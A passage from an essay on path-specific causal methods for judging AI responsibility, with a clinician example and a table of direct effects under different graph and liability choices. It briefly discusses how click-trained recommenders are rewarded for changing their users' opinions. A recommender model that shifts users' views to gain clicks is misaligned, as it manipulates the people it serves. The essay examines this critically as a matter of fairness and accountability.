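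The objection applies less to AI systems, because an experimenter can change a recommendation and leave everything before it as it was. It applies more to the user's half of the calculation, because scoring a recommender as if a user's politics had never changed means imagining someone with the user's old opinions and all of their new experiences. It isn't always clear who that person would be.

### Why draw the paths at all

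The main defence of these methods is that they make value judgements easier to see. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* argues that causal language can do this by making people state which pathways they accept. A university that says "we treat department choice as the applicant's own" gives its critics a more specific claim to dispute than one that says only that its admissions are fair.

Ordinary training also involves a value judgement. It rewards a recommender for every path that leads to a click, including paths that run through changes in its users, even if nobody at the company ever discussed whether it should. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares ignoring such influence to the discredited idea that an algorithm must be fair if it never sees anyone's race. On this view, path-specific methods replace a value judgement that was already there but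 hidden.

I think that is right as far as it goes, but a graph can hide judgements too.

 Readers can argue with an arrow that is in front of them, but they may not notice that somebody left out the nurse. One remedy is to repeat the calculation under each of the reasonable choices. For the regulator who holds developers responsible for a direct effect above 0.2, the clinician example gives:

| How the analyst assigns the effect | Direct effect, compared with recommending fluids | Direct effect, compared with recommending nothing |
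|---|---|---|
| Interaction counted with the clinicians | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Interaction counted with the AI | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Nurse's preparation also counted as a human response | 0 | 0 |

The developer is liable in only one of the six cells, but that count doesn't measure the strength of its case, because some cells are much easier to defend than others. If the nurse had no discretion, the bottom row drops out. If the hospital would otherwise have used an AI that recommended fluids, the right-hand column does too. The regulator then has to decide only who is responsible for the interaction, a much narrower question than whether the AI was to blame. With a threshold of 0.3, even that question would not matter, because the verdict would be the same in every cell.

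The table helps only if the analyst reports all of it. A developer who sees the figures first can choose the graph with the nurse in it, and an opponent can choose the one cell above 0.2. Both calculations would be correct. A regulator could prevent such selective reporting by requiring each side to commit to its graph, its reference action and its rule for the interaction before anyone calculates the results.
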